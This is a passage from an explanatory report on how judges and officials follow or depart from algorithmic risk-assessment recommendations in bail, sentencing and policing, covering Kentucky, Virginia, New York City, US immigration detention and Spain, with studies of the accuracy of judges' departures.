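Stevenson found that judges in rural counties, where most defendants are white, increased non-financial release much more than judges in the rest of Kentucky. White defendants therefore gained more overall. After allowing for different trends in different regions, she found that the law had no effect on racial disparities in pretrial detention.

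Suppose, for example, that a rural county has 90 white and 10 Black defendants, and a city has 50 of each. Rural judges raise the rate of non-financial release by 20 percentage points for both groups, and city judges raise it by 5. White defendants gain 14.6 points on average and Black defendants gain 7.5, although every judge treated both groups alike.

A gap that comes from geography still harms Black defendants in the city, but it would call for a different remedy. If city judges ignore the recommendation, the state could try to make them follow it more often. Requiring each judge to justify treating Black and white defendants differently would achieve nothing in this example, because no judge does so.

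Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, found that judges in whiter counties responded more to the law, much as Stevenson had found. But even among cases before the same judge, departures from the recommendation were more common for Black defendants of moderate risk than for similar white defendants. Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* reports this finding, though it credits the study to Stevenson, and attributes the disparity to judges reading "moderate" as close to low risk for white defendants and as a sign of higher risk for Black defendants.

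Bail records can't confirm that explanation because they show judges' decisions but not how judges understood the word "moderate." The word was vague enough to make the explanation plausible, though, since judges heard only the label and not the points. Judges could also learn a defendant's race. The officers didn't mention it on the sample calls, but the judges' forms listed it at the time, and a name and county together can suggest it.

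The two findings on race are compatible. Stevenson measured who stayed in jail, across all risk levels. Albright's result concerns the first bail decision at one risk level, and a judge's demand for money doesn't always keep a person in jail. Still, a duty to explain is supposed to help when judges depart, and in Kentucky it can't have helped much. A judge could give "flight risk" as a valid reason for demanding money from a Black defendant, then release a similar white defendant without having to give a reason.

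*Disparate Justice: Where Kentuckians Live Determines Whether They Stay in Jail*, a report by the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, shows that geography still mattered after the 2011 law. It also reports that nearly 60% of cases were subject to money bail. Before the law, judges in Albright's sample required money or ordered detention in 68% of cases. The two figures don't cover identical cases, but they suggest that much of the old practice continued, even though the law was meant to end it for about nine in ten defendants.

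### Isolating the recommendation

Stevenson measured the combined effect of everything that changed in June 2011, while Albright (2025) tried to isolate the effect of the recommendation. Albright's data cover district judges' initial bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013. The paper describes about 131,000 cases, but its main results table has 142,466. Albright excluded the offences for which police were now supposed to issue citations, so that the change in policing wouldn't distort the comparison.

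The first of Albright's two designs compares changes over time in two groups, a method called differences-in-differences. Before the law, 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants got lenient bail (no money required). Afterwards, their rate rose by about 15 percentage points more than the rate for high-risk defendants, an increase of roughly 50% relative to the original 31%. The method assumes that the two rates would have moved in parallel without the law. They did so before it, but the data cover less than three months of that period because the checklist's weights changed in March 2011.

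The share of people released without paying rose at every score from 0 to 13. It rose by 14.8 percentage points, from 60%, for people who scored 0, and by 10.1 percentage points, from 18%, for people who scored 13, as Cole did. People with Cole's score gained the most in relative terms, but only about 28% of them now went home without paying, so Cole would most likely still have had to find the money.

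The second design is limited to defendants near the cut-off. People with 13 and 14 points pose nearly the same risk, but only those with 13 have a recommendation. After the law, the rate of lenient bail was 12.7 percentage points higher just below the cut-off than just above it.

Albright couldn't attribute the whole gap in lenient bail to the recommendation, because two other things also change at the cut-off. The officer says "moderate" below it and "high" above it, and the share of defendants with a prior felony conviction jumps from about 40% to about 60%. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that from the gap after the law leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation. Only 16% of people with a score of 14 got lenient bail, so this is an increase of about 40%.

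The law required judges to consider the risk level, which the officer might not have mentioned to them before. If some judges were hearing the levels for the first time, part of the 6.2 points would come from hearing the level itself.

Albright estimated how often judges used the risk label before the law by looking at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. Being labelled low instead of moderate raised the rate of lenient bail by 9.9 percentage points after the law and by 7.9 points before it. If the label affects judges equally whenever they hear it, they must have used it in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9 ÷ 9.9).

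The correction then takes three steps:

1. The earlier gap of 6.5 points at the high-risk cut-off combines the label's effect, diluted to 80%, with the effect of felony records. If felony records contributed nothing, the full effect of the label would be 6.5 ÷ 0.8, or 8.1 points. This is the most it could be.
2. The law brought the label into the other 20% of cases, which could have raised lenient bail by up to 0.2 × 8.1, or 1.6 points.
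3. Taking this from 6.2 leaves at least 4.6 points for the recommendation.

The recommendation therefore increased the rate of lenient bail near the cut-off by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, a relative increase of 30–40%. Out of a hundred defendants like Cole, only about five or six avoided money bail because of the recommendation.

The lower figure depends heavily on the 80%. If judges had used the levels in only half of cases before the law, the label's effect could be as high as 13 points, and half of that would account for the whole 6.2. The 80% comes from a comparison with very little data from before the law, and the difference between 7.9 and 9.9 isn't statistically significant. So the 30–40% range looks more precise than it is.

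Albright's other check is more convincing because it does not depend on this arithmetic. About 7% of cases involved a misdemeanour charge against a person who scored no points on the risk checklist. Judges could easily see without the checklist that someone with no record on a petty charge was a low risk, so the label gave them almost no new information about these defendants, except that the law now favoured releasing them. The share given lenient bail still rose by 14–15 percentage points, from 66%.

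### Blame, obedience or the work of explaining

These results fit Albright's theory that a recommendation reduces the blame judges face, but they also fit other explanations. The recommendation and whatever duty there was to explain a departure took effect together, for the same defendants. Either less blame for releasing someone or more effort to set money bail would make judges more lenient with low- and moderate-risk defendants without changing how they treat high-risk ones. Neither Stevenson's study nor Albright's isolates the duty's effect.

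Judges may also have read the policy as an order from the legislature, since it uses the word "shall". If so, Kentucky's experience may overstate the effect of a county grid that is not backed by a statute.

The duty to give a reason took little effort, which is evidence that it wasn't the main cause. A judge can say "flight risk" in a second, and it's hard to believe that judges released thousands of people to save that second. But the discomfort of giving a reason may matter more than the time. Before the law, a judge could name a sum and move on. Afterward, the judge had to tell a court employee, in effect, that the legislature was wrong about this defendant, perhaps twenty times in a shift.

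The way the effect faded fits this kind of burden rather well. The first few refusals might feel awkward, but by the hundredth the phrase is automatic and the awkwardness is gone. Protection from blame, by contrast, should last as long as the law does, unless judges discover that it doesn't work. But the records would show the same pattern if judges obeyed the new law at first and then stopped bothering.

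Other natural experiments can have the same problem. Albright cites a 2024 paper by Hausman on US immigration detention, where the release rate fell by 50% after the authorities removed release recommendations from their risk tool. They changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so it is unclear which change caused the drop.

### Data that could separate the explanations

Kentucky's drug cases offer one possible test of whether requiring written reasons affects bail decisions. From June 2011, a judge who refused release to a defendant charged with one of the listed drug offences had to write an order giving reasons, while for most other charges a few spoken words were enough. A researcher could compare moderate-risk drug defendants with moderate-risk defendants facing other charges of similar seriousness. If lenient bail rose much more in the drug cases, the written reasons would be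 a plausible cause, but so would the separate presumption of release that the drug section created. It would also help to count how often judges wrote the orders, because the requirement can't have had much effect if they ignored it.

The same cases slightly complicate Albright's comparison. Some high-risk drug defendants gained a presumption of release in June 2011, so the law affected part of the high-risk group too. If judges became more lenient with them, the estimated effect of the recommendation is too small. For some low- and moderate-risk defendants, the law added a duty for judges to explain themselves in writing as well as a recommendation, which would make the estimate too large. The first problem is probably minor, because in Albright's raw figures the high-risk rates are nearly identical before and after the law.

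The 2015 bill could have provided a clearer test because, in the drug cases, it would have required better reasons and stronger evidence without changing the presumption of release. A rise in releases would then have had to come from those two requirements, though not necessarily from the requirement for better reasons.

Defendants who can easily pay offer another way to separate the effect of less blame from the burden of explaining. In the earlier model of a judge's choice, less blame raises the risk threshold for asking for money by the same proportion for every defendant, while the burden of explaining raises it by the same number of percentage points. With the same invented numbers as before, consider a defendant who has a 50% chance of staying in jail if the judge asks for money. Cutting blame from 5 to 4 raises the threshold from 20% to 25%, and so does adding a burden of 0.25 for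 giving a reason. For a defendant who can pay more easily and has only a 10% chance of staying in jail, the cut in blame raises the threshold from 4% to 5%, but the burden of explaining raises it from 4% to 9%.

If the burden of explaining mattered, the law should have moved judges' thresholds about as far for defendants with money as for those without it. If blame mattered, the thresholds should have moved less for defendants with money. Kentucky's checklist included verified means of support, which roughly indicates who can pay. The comparison would need care, because the number of decisions that change also depends on how many defendants fall between the old and new thresholds. It also couldn't separate blame from obedience, because both raise the threshold by a fixed proportion.

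Recordings of the calls would be more useful than any of these comparisons. They would show how often the officer mentioned the recommendation, whether the judge gave a reason, and how much effort that seemed to take. Better still, the state could run an experiment in which officers report the risk level and recommendation on every call but ask the judge for a reason specific to the defendant on only a random half. Since the calls would otherwise be the same, any difference in departures would have to come from the request.

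### Kentucky since 2023

The law's basic arrangement remains in the text on FindLaw, current as of January 2025. Judges must consider the pretrial risk assessment along with the factors in a separate section on setting the amount of bail. This requirement applies only to a "verified and eligible defendant", meaning someone whom the pretrial agency can interview and assess and whose identity it can confirm. Judges must still release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring them to post money, and the daily credit is still $100.

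In a set of slides, the Kentucky Court of Justice (2026), the state's court system, describes the PSA as a tool to assist judges, who must still weigh the other factors. The slides also describe a protocol, authorised by the state Supreme Court, for releasing people before their first court appearance. The pretrial agency administers this protocol, so the question of a judge's departure does not arise for anyone released under it.

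A 2026 bill in the Kentucky General Assembly would remove the instruction that judges consider the assessment alongside the other factors, and would define low and moderate risk by reference to a new subsection on the tool. The state would have to test the tool regularly and adjust it so that it predicts accurately for every race, ethnic group and gender. The bill would also narrow the release provision by requiring, in addition to a low or moderate risk, that the charge be a violation, a misdemeanour or a Class D felony, the least serious kind of felony in Kentucky.

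If the bill passed in that form, the tool's rating would seem to settle the defendant's risk group, and a judge who disagreed would have to depart from it openly. Under the present text, a judge who decides that a moderate-risk defendant is really a high risk can instead argue that the order to release doesn't apply.

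## How often judges follow the score, and why

Kentucky's judges often departed from what risk scores recommended, even after the 2011 law. Elsewhere, judges follow the recommendations in anywhere from under half to 95% of cases.

The newer figures in the table come from four publications. Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019) studies Virginia's courts in the early 2000s, and the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* covers the same courts in the year to June 2025. *Redesigning NYC's Pretrial Release Assessment* (2021) is by ideas42, a design firm that helped New York City rewrite its bail assessment. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes a police tool.

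| Decision | What the policy or tool recommended | Share followed | Direction of departures | Reason required to depart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal parole, 1980–82 | A range of months | 83–86% | Both | Yes, specific and written |
| Bail, Philadelphia, 1981–82 | Release, or a range of money bail | 76% | Both | Requested, but missing in 35% of departures |
| Bail, Kentucky, after June 2011 | Release without money bail | 57% (low risk), 31% (moderate risk) | Harsher | A few spoken words at most, in ordinary cases |
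| Bail, New York City, early 2020 | Release on recognisance | 69–75% | Harsher | Not reported |
| Sentencing of low-risk drug and property offenders, Virginia, early 2000s | An alternative to prison or jail | 44% | Harsher | No, if the sentence is within the ordinary range |
| The same, year to June 2025 | The same | 49% | Harsher | The same |
| All sentencing under guidelines, Virginia, year to June 2025 | A range of months | 81% | Both | Yes, written |
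| Police protection from partner violence, Spain, 2014 study | A risk level | 95% | Harsher | Not reported |

American judges rejected lenient recommendations in from a quarter to more than two-thirds of cases. *Pretrial risk assessment instruments in practice* (Copp, Casey and colleagues, 2022) found that judges in a large county in the south-eastern United States also often chose something harsher than the tool recommended, frequently with a financial condition, and especially for Black and Latino defendants. Adopting the tool did little to shorten detention or increase non-financial release.

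These rates are much less informative about recommendations to detain. McLaughlin and Spiess's model predicts that judges will find those the hardest to reject, so a court could ignore its tool's advice to release some people and still defer to its advice to detain others.

Judges say they follow recommendations more often than most of the bail figures suggest. In a national survey by DeMichele and colleagues, 79% said they always or often decided in line with the recommendation, but only 63% said they always or often agreed with the score. The difference suggests that some judges follow scores they disagree with, perhaps out of deference.

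### Matches that would have happened anyway

The Philadelphia judges who never saw the bail grid still matched it more often than not, and New York City's high rate of agreement may be due even more to coincidence. The city's old assessment recommended release on recognisance for about 35% of defendants, and the new one, in an analysis by its developers, for 88%. If a judge never looked at the form and released 72% of all defendants on recognisance, regardless of what the tool recommended, that judge would appear to follow about 72% of the recommendations to release, close to the real figure. State law also changed in January 2020, the month the new form came into use, and greatly reduced the kinds of cases in which judges could set bail, so some of the releases that match the form would have happened because of the law alone.

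The rate also depends on what counts as agreement. When Virginia's score recommends an alternative punishment, the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission records the judge as agreeing with the guidelines whether the judge grants the alternative or refuses it and imposes an ordinary prison or jail term. Suppose a court convicts Cole of the theft, the guidelines suggest one to two years, and the score recommends probation instead. The Commission would still count an 18-month prison sentence as agreement. By this method, judges agreed with the guidelines in 88% of the 4,225 cases with a score in the year to June 2025, even though they refused about half of the alternatives the score recommended.

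Virginia judges must write a reason for going outside the guideline range, and they stayed inside it or took a recommended alternative in 81% of cases. They don't have to give a reason for refusing an alternative, and they refused 51% of them. The duty to explain may account for part of this difference, but there is no way to tell how much. Habit probably accounts for some of the 81%. Since 2009, lawmakers have also considered judges' compliance with the guidelines when deciding whether to reappoint them, and refusing an alternative doesn't count against a judge.

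The state's sexual assault cases suggest that the duty to give written reasons is a weak deterrent. In these cases, a high score raises the top of the range by 50%, 100% or 300%, so the judge can impose a longer sentence without writing a reason. In the year to June 2025, judges went above the ordinary range for 12 of the 72 offenders with a high score (17%), and four of those sentences were so long that they needed a reason anyway. For the other 181 offenders, any sentence above the range needed a written reason, and judges went above it 42 times (23%). The numbers are small, and the two groups' ordinary ranges differ.

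Averages also hide how much judges differ from one another. In a policy brief, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the strictest judges in Virginia gave alternatives to only about 20% of low-risk offenders and the most lenient to almost 70%. It is hard to call this a culture of deference, or of defiance. What the score was worth to a defendant depended on who was sitting. (Some strict judges may have had little choice, because their counties offered few alternatives such as drug treatment.)

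### Virginia's experience with scores at sentencing

Stevenson and Doleac studied what the scores changed, as well as how often judges followed them. Since July 2002, courts throughout Virginia have been supposed to score people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences if they have no violent convictions and their guideline sentence is jail or prison. If a person scores below a cut-off, a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" is ticked on the cover sheet. The alternative may be probation, or a short jail term for someone who would otherwise go to prison.

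People just below the cut-off closely resemble people just above it, but the score recommends an alternative to jail or prison only for those below. They were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. So the recommendation did influence judges, or the prosecutors negotiating pleas, but it kept only about six of every hundred people near the cut-off out of custody. The 44% adherence rate greatly overstates the score's effect, partly because judges also gave alternatives to 16% of the people for whom the score didn't recommend one.

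Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders who were eligible for a score with those who weren't, before and after scores were introduced. Jail and prison terms for drug and property offenders didn't change on average. Sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of offenders with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest. The form could only recommend leniency, but judges seem to have treated the lack of a recommendation as advice to sentence more harshly.

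Locking up riskier people and releasing safer ones should reduce crime even if the total number in custody stays the same. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence of such a reduction. In their main comparison, new felony convictions within three years rose by about one percentage point. On some other measures, new charges may have fallen after five or seven years, but sentences also grew slightly in that sample. Longer sentences would reduce crime even if judges had not become better at choosing whom to lock up. The 2024 version of the study, published in the *American Economic Journal*, also reports no detectable gain in public safety.

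### Leniency for young defendants

The result was disappointing partly because judges didn't want to jail the people with the highest risk scores. Young people reoffend more, so the form gave anyone under 30 an extra 13 points, while having been in prison or jail five or more times added only nine. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, since a 20-year-old is more impulsive and may be less to blame.

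Stevenson and Doleac found that judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to give an alternative to jail or prison to someone under 23 than to an older person with the same score and guideline sentence. Even so, the scores raised young defendants' chance of going to jail or prison by 4 percentage points and their sentences by about 12%, relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increases would have been about 15 points and 50%. Judges' discretion therefore prevented about three-quarters of each increase.

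A judge can depart from the recommendation without disagreeing about risk. The judge may accept that a 20-year-old is likely to steal again and still think prison is the wrong response. A researcher who counts only new crimes will record that decision as a bad prediction.

Under Virginia's rules, judges usually had to give a written reason for granting an alternative sentence to a high-scoring defendant, because it fell below the guidelines range. They usually needed no written reason to deny a low-scoring defendant an alternative, because the ordinary sentence was still within the range. Judges favoured the young in both groups, so in some cases they evidently thought leniency was worth explaining in writing.

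Stevenson and Doleac also tested whether judges departed because they knew something about risk that wasn't on the form. They built a second prediction of reoffending from the court records and found no link between it and the decision to depart. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because the prediction used criminal history, age and similar facts, and so couldn't reflect anything a judge learned from hearing the defendant speak.

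Across the state, the scores didn't measurably change the gap between Black and white defendants' sentences, although the estimates don't rule out a moderate increase. Among the judges who responded most to the score, Black defendants' sentences grew by about 17% relative to white defendants'. This happened partly because Black defendants had higher scores, and partly because these judges were harsher on them than on white defendants with the same score.

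### The score as political cover

After the sex-offence score took effect in 2001, people convicted of rape were 5 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 24% shorter. This happened even though lawmakers had wanted longer sentences for the highest-risk offenders and the score could only lengthen the sentencing range.

Stevenson and Doleac think a low score protected judges from blame. They call this the Willie Horton hypothesis, after a prisoner whose crimes featured in political attack advertisements in the 1980s. A judge who gives a rapist a shorter sentence can point to the low score if the man offends again. Several judges told them much the same in interviews. Albright's model uses the same mechanism, in which a recommendation shifts some of the blame away from the judge.

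They consider it less likely that the score taught judges that sex offenders were safer than they had thought, because the form ranked defendants but gave no reoffending rates. But the ranking alone may have reassured judges who had treated every such defendant as a possible serial offender, since it put most of them outside the high-risk levels. Either way, these judges responded to the score in a direction its designers hadn't intended.

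Judges seem to have used the drug and property score less over time. In a later survey, only half of Virginia's judges said they always or almost always considered it, and 38% said they relied mainly on experience. One judge told researchers that using the score was like going to a psychic.

Lawyers often settle the sentence in a plea bargain, before a judge could defer to the score. About 90% of the state's guideline cases in the year to June 2025 ended in guilty pleas, and many plea agreements fix the sentence. A prosecutor or probation officer fills in the form, so both sides may know the result while they negotiate. In the early 2000s, courts skipped the form in perhaps 30% of cases that seemed to need it, reportedly more often when the parties had already agreed on a sentence.

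### Immigration officers lose the option to recommend release

The strongest sign of deference to risk tools comes from immigration officers rather than judges. When US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests someone, an officer decides whether to detain or release the person, with advice from a computer tool. Until June 2017, the tool could recommend release or detention, or refer the case to a supervisor. ICE then removed the option to recommend release.

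Hausman (2025) reports in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* that releases fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5%, although officers could still release people. The tool now recommended detention for people it might once have recommended releasing, yet officers followed its detention recommendations almost as often as before. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule an officer who released someone against the tool's advice.

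The NYCLU, which sued ICE for records, says that the tool now recommends detention for everyone and that an officer has to override it to release someone. Hausman's description allows for referrals to a supervisor, but both accounts agree that release had become a departure from the tool's recommendation. Under the model of a judge's choice, an officer who releases someone then takes on the burden of departing and loses the protection of having followed a recommendation.

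The change was sudden, so a gradual shift in enforcement policy is an unlikely cause. But Hausman acknowledges in the introduction that ICE also changed the tool's predictions on the same day, a change Albright mentions too. If the tool began to rate people as more dangerous, some officers may have detained them because of the rating. Supervisors were also blocking more releases, so the officers' decisions explain only part of the drop.

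### Spain's police and prisons

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man who has abused his partner will do so again. The estimated risk level determines how the police protect the woman, from occasional discreet checks to a round-the-clock guard. An officer who thinks the danger is greater can raise the level. According to AlgorithmWatch, a 2014 study found that officers kept the automatic result in 95% of cases.

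Critics rely heavily on the 95% figure. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* concludes from it that the police are in effect leaving the decision to an algorithm. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* also cites it. But the BBC and AlgorithmWatch both trace the figure to the same study, which is now twelve years old, so their agreement adds no new evidence. The accounts also mention a power to raise the risk level but not one to lower it. If officers can't lower it, they have fewer ways to depart from the score than an American judge does, and that alone will make their rate of following it look higher.

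Officers may agree with the system for reasons other than trust. Round-the-clock protection takes a lot of officers, so a police station has a practical reason not to raise a woman's risk level. Another account of an audit, in the AI Incident Database, reports that officers raise the level even less often when they feel overworked. This could be because departing from the score takes effort, but overworked officers may also be thinking about who would have to provide the extra protection.

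In Lina's case, a chief inspector told the BBC that the system's calculations are usually adequate but that something had gone wrong with hers. Deferring to the score in a case like this can leave someone with too little protection, whereas advocates for defendants in American bail courts mostly worry that deference will lead to unnecessary detention.

Catalonia's prisons use a different tool, RisCanvi, to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. Staff don't have to accept its result, but AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that staff evaluations match it in "the great majority" of cases. Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, thinks staff mostly accept the result by default. That may be right, but agreement would also be high if staff independently reached the same obvious conclusions from the same facts.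 Telling these two explanations apart would take something like the Philadelphia experiment, with some staff deciding before they saw the result.

Elsewhere in Spain, prisons still use a score developed about thirty years ago when deciding on temporary release. The prison service told Civio, for *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases* (2025), that the score is only one tool and that the prison team decides based on its full study of the person. Civio nonetheless describes the score as a compelling reason in court. Even if the prison team did not defer to the score, a judge reviewing a refusal could do so because the score seems to support it.

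### Judges' own accounts

Interviews help to explain why the same judge follows one score and ignores the next, though they can't establish how often judges defer. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 bail judges in four large American courts in 2022 and 2023 and watched hearings in one of the courts. Most of the judges used the scores when they found them useful, rather than trusting them fully or rejecting them.

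Lack of time was one reason judges followed the score. One judge described running into court with no preparation, opening the file and going straight to the page with the score. Others paid attention mainly to very high or very low scores because they found middling ones uninformative.

Judges also used scores as protection. One admitted citing the score when a victim wanted someone locked up and the judge preferred release. Another judge dismissed a 62-year-old's high score after he was caught with a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score came from an old criminal record. At a later hearing, the same judge jailed a man with a low score because he had carried a gun with an extended magazine, which didn't affect his score.

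Esthappan concludes that judges use scores selectively to justify punishment. The interviews seem more mixed, since one judge used the score to justify a release that a victim opposed. But in the hearings Esthappan watched, judges rejected inconvenient scores with a stock formula, saying "despite" the score and then adding a perfunctory remark about the case. This would probably have satisfied a rule that required only a spoken reason.

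In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) asked eight judges from two states, all in courts that used the PSA, to think aloud while deciding invented bail cases. The judges first checked whether the charge was a felony and whether the case involved violence, then skimmed the facts behind the scores. One said of the assessments, "I never look at these, honestly". Others said they relied on the facts but deferred to the recommendation when it was extreme, or when it was so close to their own view that consistency mattered more to them than the difference.

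One judge followed the PSA's recommendations because of a request made in training, which was meant to let researchers evaluate them, although the PSA's promoters say that judges are free to depart from them. A high adherence rate in that court would partly reflect that request.

The judges also saw how small changes to a defendant's record would alter the recommendation. For Cole in Kentucky, such a note might have said that losing his job would move him from moderate to high risk. The note is meant to warn the judge that the recommendation could easily have been different. At first the judges thought the changes had really happened. After the researchers corrected them, the judges ignored the information because, they said, they had to decide about the actual defendant. Only one said that a large shift in the recommendation after a small change to the record might make them question the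 tool. So telling judges that a case is borderline may not make them more willing to depart from the recommendation.

In New York City, ideas42 interviewed 21 judges and found that the prosecutor's recommendation influenced them much more than the risk assessment did. The prosecutor spoke in person, while the assessment was a sheet of paper in a packet. ideas42 suggests judges felt they needed reasons to disagree with the prosecutor but not to agree. If so, a duty to explain departures from the score might help simply by making judges justify their decisions to someone other than the prosecutor.

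Some judges interviewed by DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues for *The Intuitive-Override Model* described a more principled difficulty. The score was based on other people, while they were trying to learn about the life of the person in front of them. DeMichele and colleagues think the score can still help by interrupting a hunch and making the judge reconsider it. That use is attractive, but the judges who turn to the score because they have no time to read the file are using it to spend less thought on the case.

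### Experiments with invented defendants

Because judges skim the forms, designers have tried to make them clearer. In New York, ideas42 changed the form to show the chance of appearing in court instead of the risk of missing it, and to use counts instead of percentages. A judge there now reads that 87 out of 100 people with a given score return to court. Zottola, Desmarais and colleagues (2023), in *Pretrial Risk Assessment, Release Recommendations, and Racial Bias*, tested both changes on 246 people who work in bail courts. Each read descriptions of invented defendants, with the risk presented in different ways. Neither the positive wording nor the counts changed their recommendations.

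The defendant's race changed how much the score mattered. Participants were more likely to recommend conditions for high-risk white defendants than for low-risk ones, but the risk level made no such difference for Black defendants. A low score therefore seems to have made participants more lenient only toward white defendants, even though the form treated both groups identically. An adherence rate that combined the two groups would hide this difference.

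Earlier experiments by Green and Chen, which Yacoby and colleagues summarise, used members of the public instead of court staff. Participants were more willing to raise their estimate of a defendant's risk in response to a tool when the defendant was Black. This doesn't fit neatly with Zottola's results, in which race made people respond less to the score. But Green and Chen measured estimates of risk, while Zottola measured recommendations about release. Someone could raise their estimate of a Black defendant's risk and still recommend the same conditions as for everyone else.

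Skeem and colleagues gave invented cases to practising judges and found that a risk assessment widened the gap between the sentences of richer and poorer defendants. Stevenson and Doleac, who describe the study, suggest that the form may bring negative stereotypes about poor people to mind. If so, Cole's lost job could count against him twice when a form asks about work, once in his points and again in the judge's impression of him.

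## Whether departures are more accurate than the score

When a duty to explain departures discourages them, it improves decisions only if most of the departures it prevents would have been mistakes. Departures probably include both sound decisions and mistakes, because judges see things that the score omits, but they also get tired and can be influenced by a terrible case they heard recently.

### The missing outcomes

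When a judge jails someone despite a recommendation to release them, nobody can observe whether that person would have come to court, so nobody can tell whether the departure was a mistake. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the judge's decision determines which outcomes they can observe.

Court records don't show whether the people a judge jails against a score's recommendation would have misbehaved if released. Suppose a score recommends releasing 100 people, and the judge releases 80 and jails 20. Of the 80 released, 12 miss court or get arrested, which is 15%. If the judge chose the 20 well, perhaps 10 of them would have misbehaved, and following the score would have produced a misconduct rate of 22%. If the judge chose badly, perhaps none would have, and the rate would have been 12%.

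This gap in the data leaves room for almost any conclusion. Angelova and colleagues studied judges' departures in a large mid-Atlantic city, first assuming that every jailed defendant would have misbehaved, and then that none would have. The share of judges who did worse than the score ranged from 0% to 98%, depending on the assumption.

### Comparing judges with the score at the same release rate

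*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, published in the *Review of Economic Studies*, narrows this range. It covers 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's own tool scores each person from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and, separately, on the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention for anyone who scores a 6 for new arrest, about 16% of cases, and some form of release for everyone else. Judges could depart from the recommendation for any reason. About 12% of the people the tool recommended releasing stayed in jail, and 54% of those it recommended detaining got out.

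A judge may depart because they want to release fewer people than the policy does, or because they disagree with the score about who is risky. Only the second reason tests the judge's skill at prediction, so the researchers compared each judge with the score at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 85 of every 100 defendants, they asked how the 85 with the lowest scores would have behaved. A judge who was stricter than the policy but ranked people as the score did would have released the same 85 and had the same misconduct rate.

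Some of those 85 will be people whom the judge jailed, so their outcomes are missing. But other judges released people like them. The court runs day and night on a rota, and for people arrested at the same time and place, it is close to chance which judge decides. This allowed the researchers to fill the gap as follows:

1. They took everyone whose score was below some cut-off and worked out, for each judge, what share of these people the judge released and what share of the released misbehaved.
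2. They drew a straight line through the 62 results and extended it to a release rate of 100%. Nobody's outcome is missing at 100%, so the height of the line there estimates how the whole group would have behaved. For all defendants it was 14.7%, and for those the tool recommended releasing, 13.8%.
3. They repeated this for other cut-offs, which gave the score's misconduct rate at every release rate the judges had chosen.
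4. They compared each judge with the score at the matching rate, and adjusted for the luck of the draw in small caseloads.

Among people released, the misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges' decisions than it would have been under the score. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the score when they departed from it and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did worse than a lottery that released the same number of people at random.

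The average is fairly certain, give or take a point. The comparison with a lottery is much less certain, with a margin of error that runs from about 40% of judges to nearly all of them. It also implies that judges were implausibly bad at choosing whom to jail. They released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those misbehaved, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released. If both figures are right, only about 9% of the people who stayed in jail would have misbehaved if released. But the 14.7% is uncertain enough that this share could be anywhere from zero to about 20%.

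Money bail makes the result less surprising. The study counts people as detained if the judge set bail they couldn't pay, even though the judge didn't directly choose to jail them. A poor defendant who would have come to court can stay in jail while a riskier one with savings goes home. The judges who did worse than the score did particularly badly in cases where they had set money bail. Part of the 2.4 points may therefore come from sorting people by wealth rather than from poor prediction.

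Angelova and colleagues add that releasing everybody would have given the city a lower misconduct rate than its judges achieved. The rate would indeed have been lower, but the number of incidents would have risen from about 13 to about 15 for every 100 defendants.

### What the better judges used

To see what separated good departures from bad ones, the researchers split the judges into a stronger and a weaker group. They defined the stronger group generously, including any judge whose estimated chance of being worse than the score was below 90%. Even so, misconduct under the stronger judges was 1.5 points lower than it would have been under the score, and under the weaker judges it was 3.5 points higher.

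The stronger and weaker judges departed from the score about equally often, at the same points on the scale, and for people with similar records. The researchers then built a statistical model of each group's decisions using only the facts that go into the score. The two models performed almost identically, but the stronger judges did better than their model and the weaker judges did worse than theirs, so the difference between the groups must have come from facts that the score leaves out.

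Judges in this city usually decided before the hearing, from a written report, so the researchers could read nearly everything the judges had read. The weaker judges were more reluctant than the stronger ones to release people with no phone number or an out-of-state address, though neither fact helped much to predict misconduct. They were also more willing to release people whom pretrial officers had flagged for an aggravating factor, such as a threat to the community, though these flags did predict misconduct.

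The groups also imposed different conditions on defendants with the same score. The weaker judges were about 10 percentage points more likely to set money bail. The stronger ones were 9 points more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment or similar conditions, and 13 points more likely to order supervision. If those conditions helped people stay out of trouble, some of the stronger judges' advantage came from choosing conditions well rather than from predicting risk better, and a written reason about the defendant's risk would not show that.

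In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the stronger judges said they gave more weight than the weaker ones to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford, and less to race. After a hearing in which someone on pretrial release was accused of a homicide or another serious violent crime, the weaker judges' release rate in unrelated cases fell by 5.6 points over the next four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate hardly changed. Across all the judges, nearly all of the drop was among non-white defendants.

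Experience, political party and a law degree made no detectable difference to whether a judge belonged to the stronger group, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely than other judges to belong to it.

### Harsher decisions without less crime

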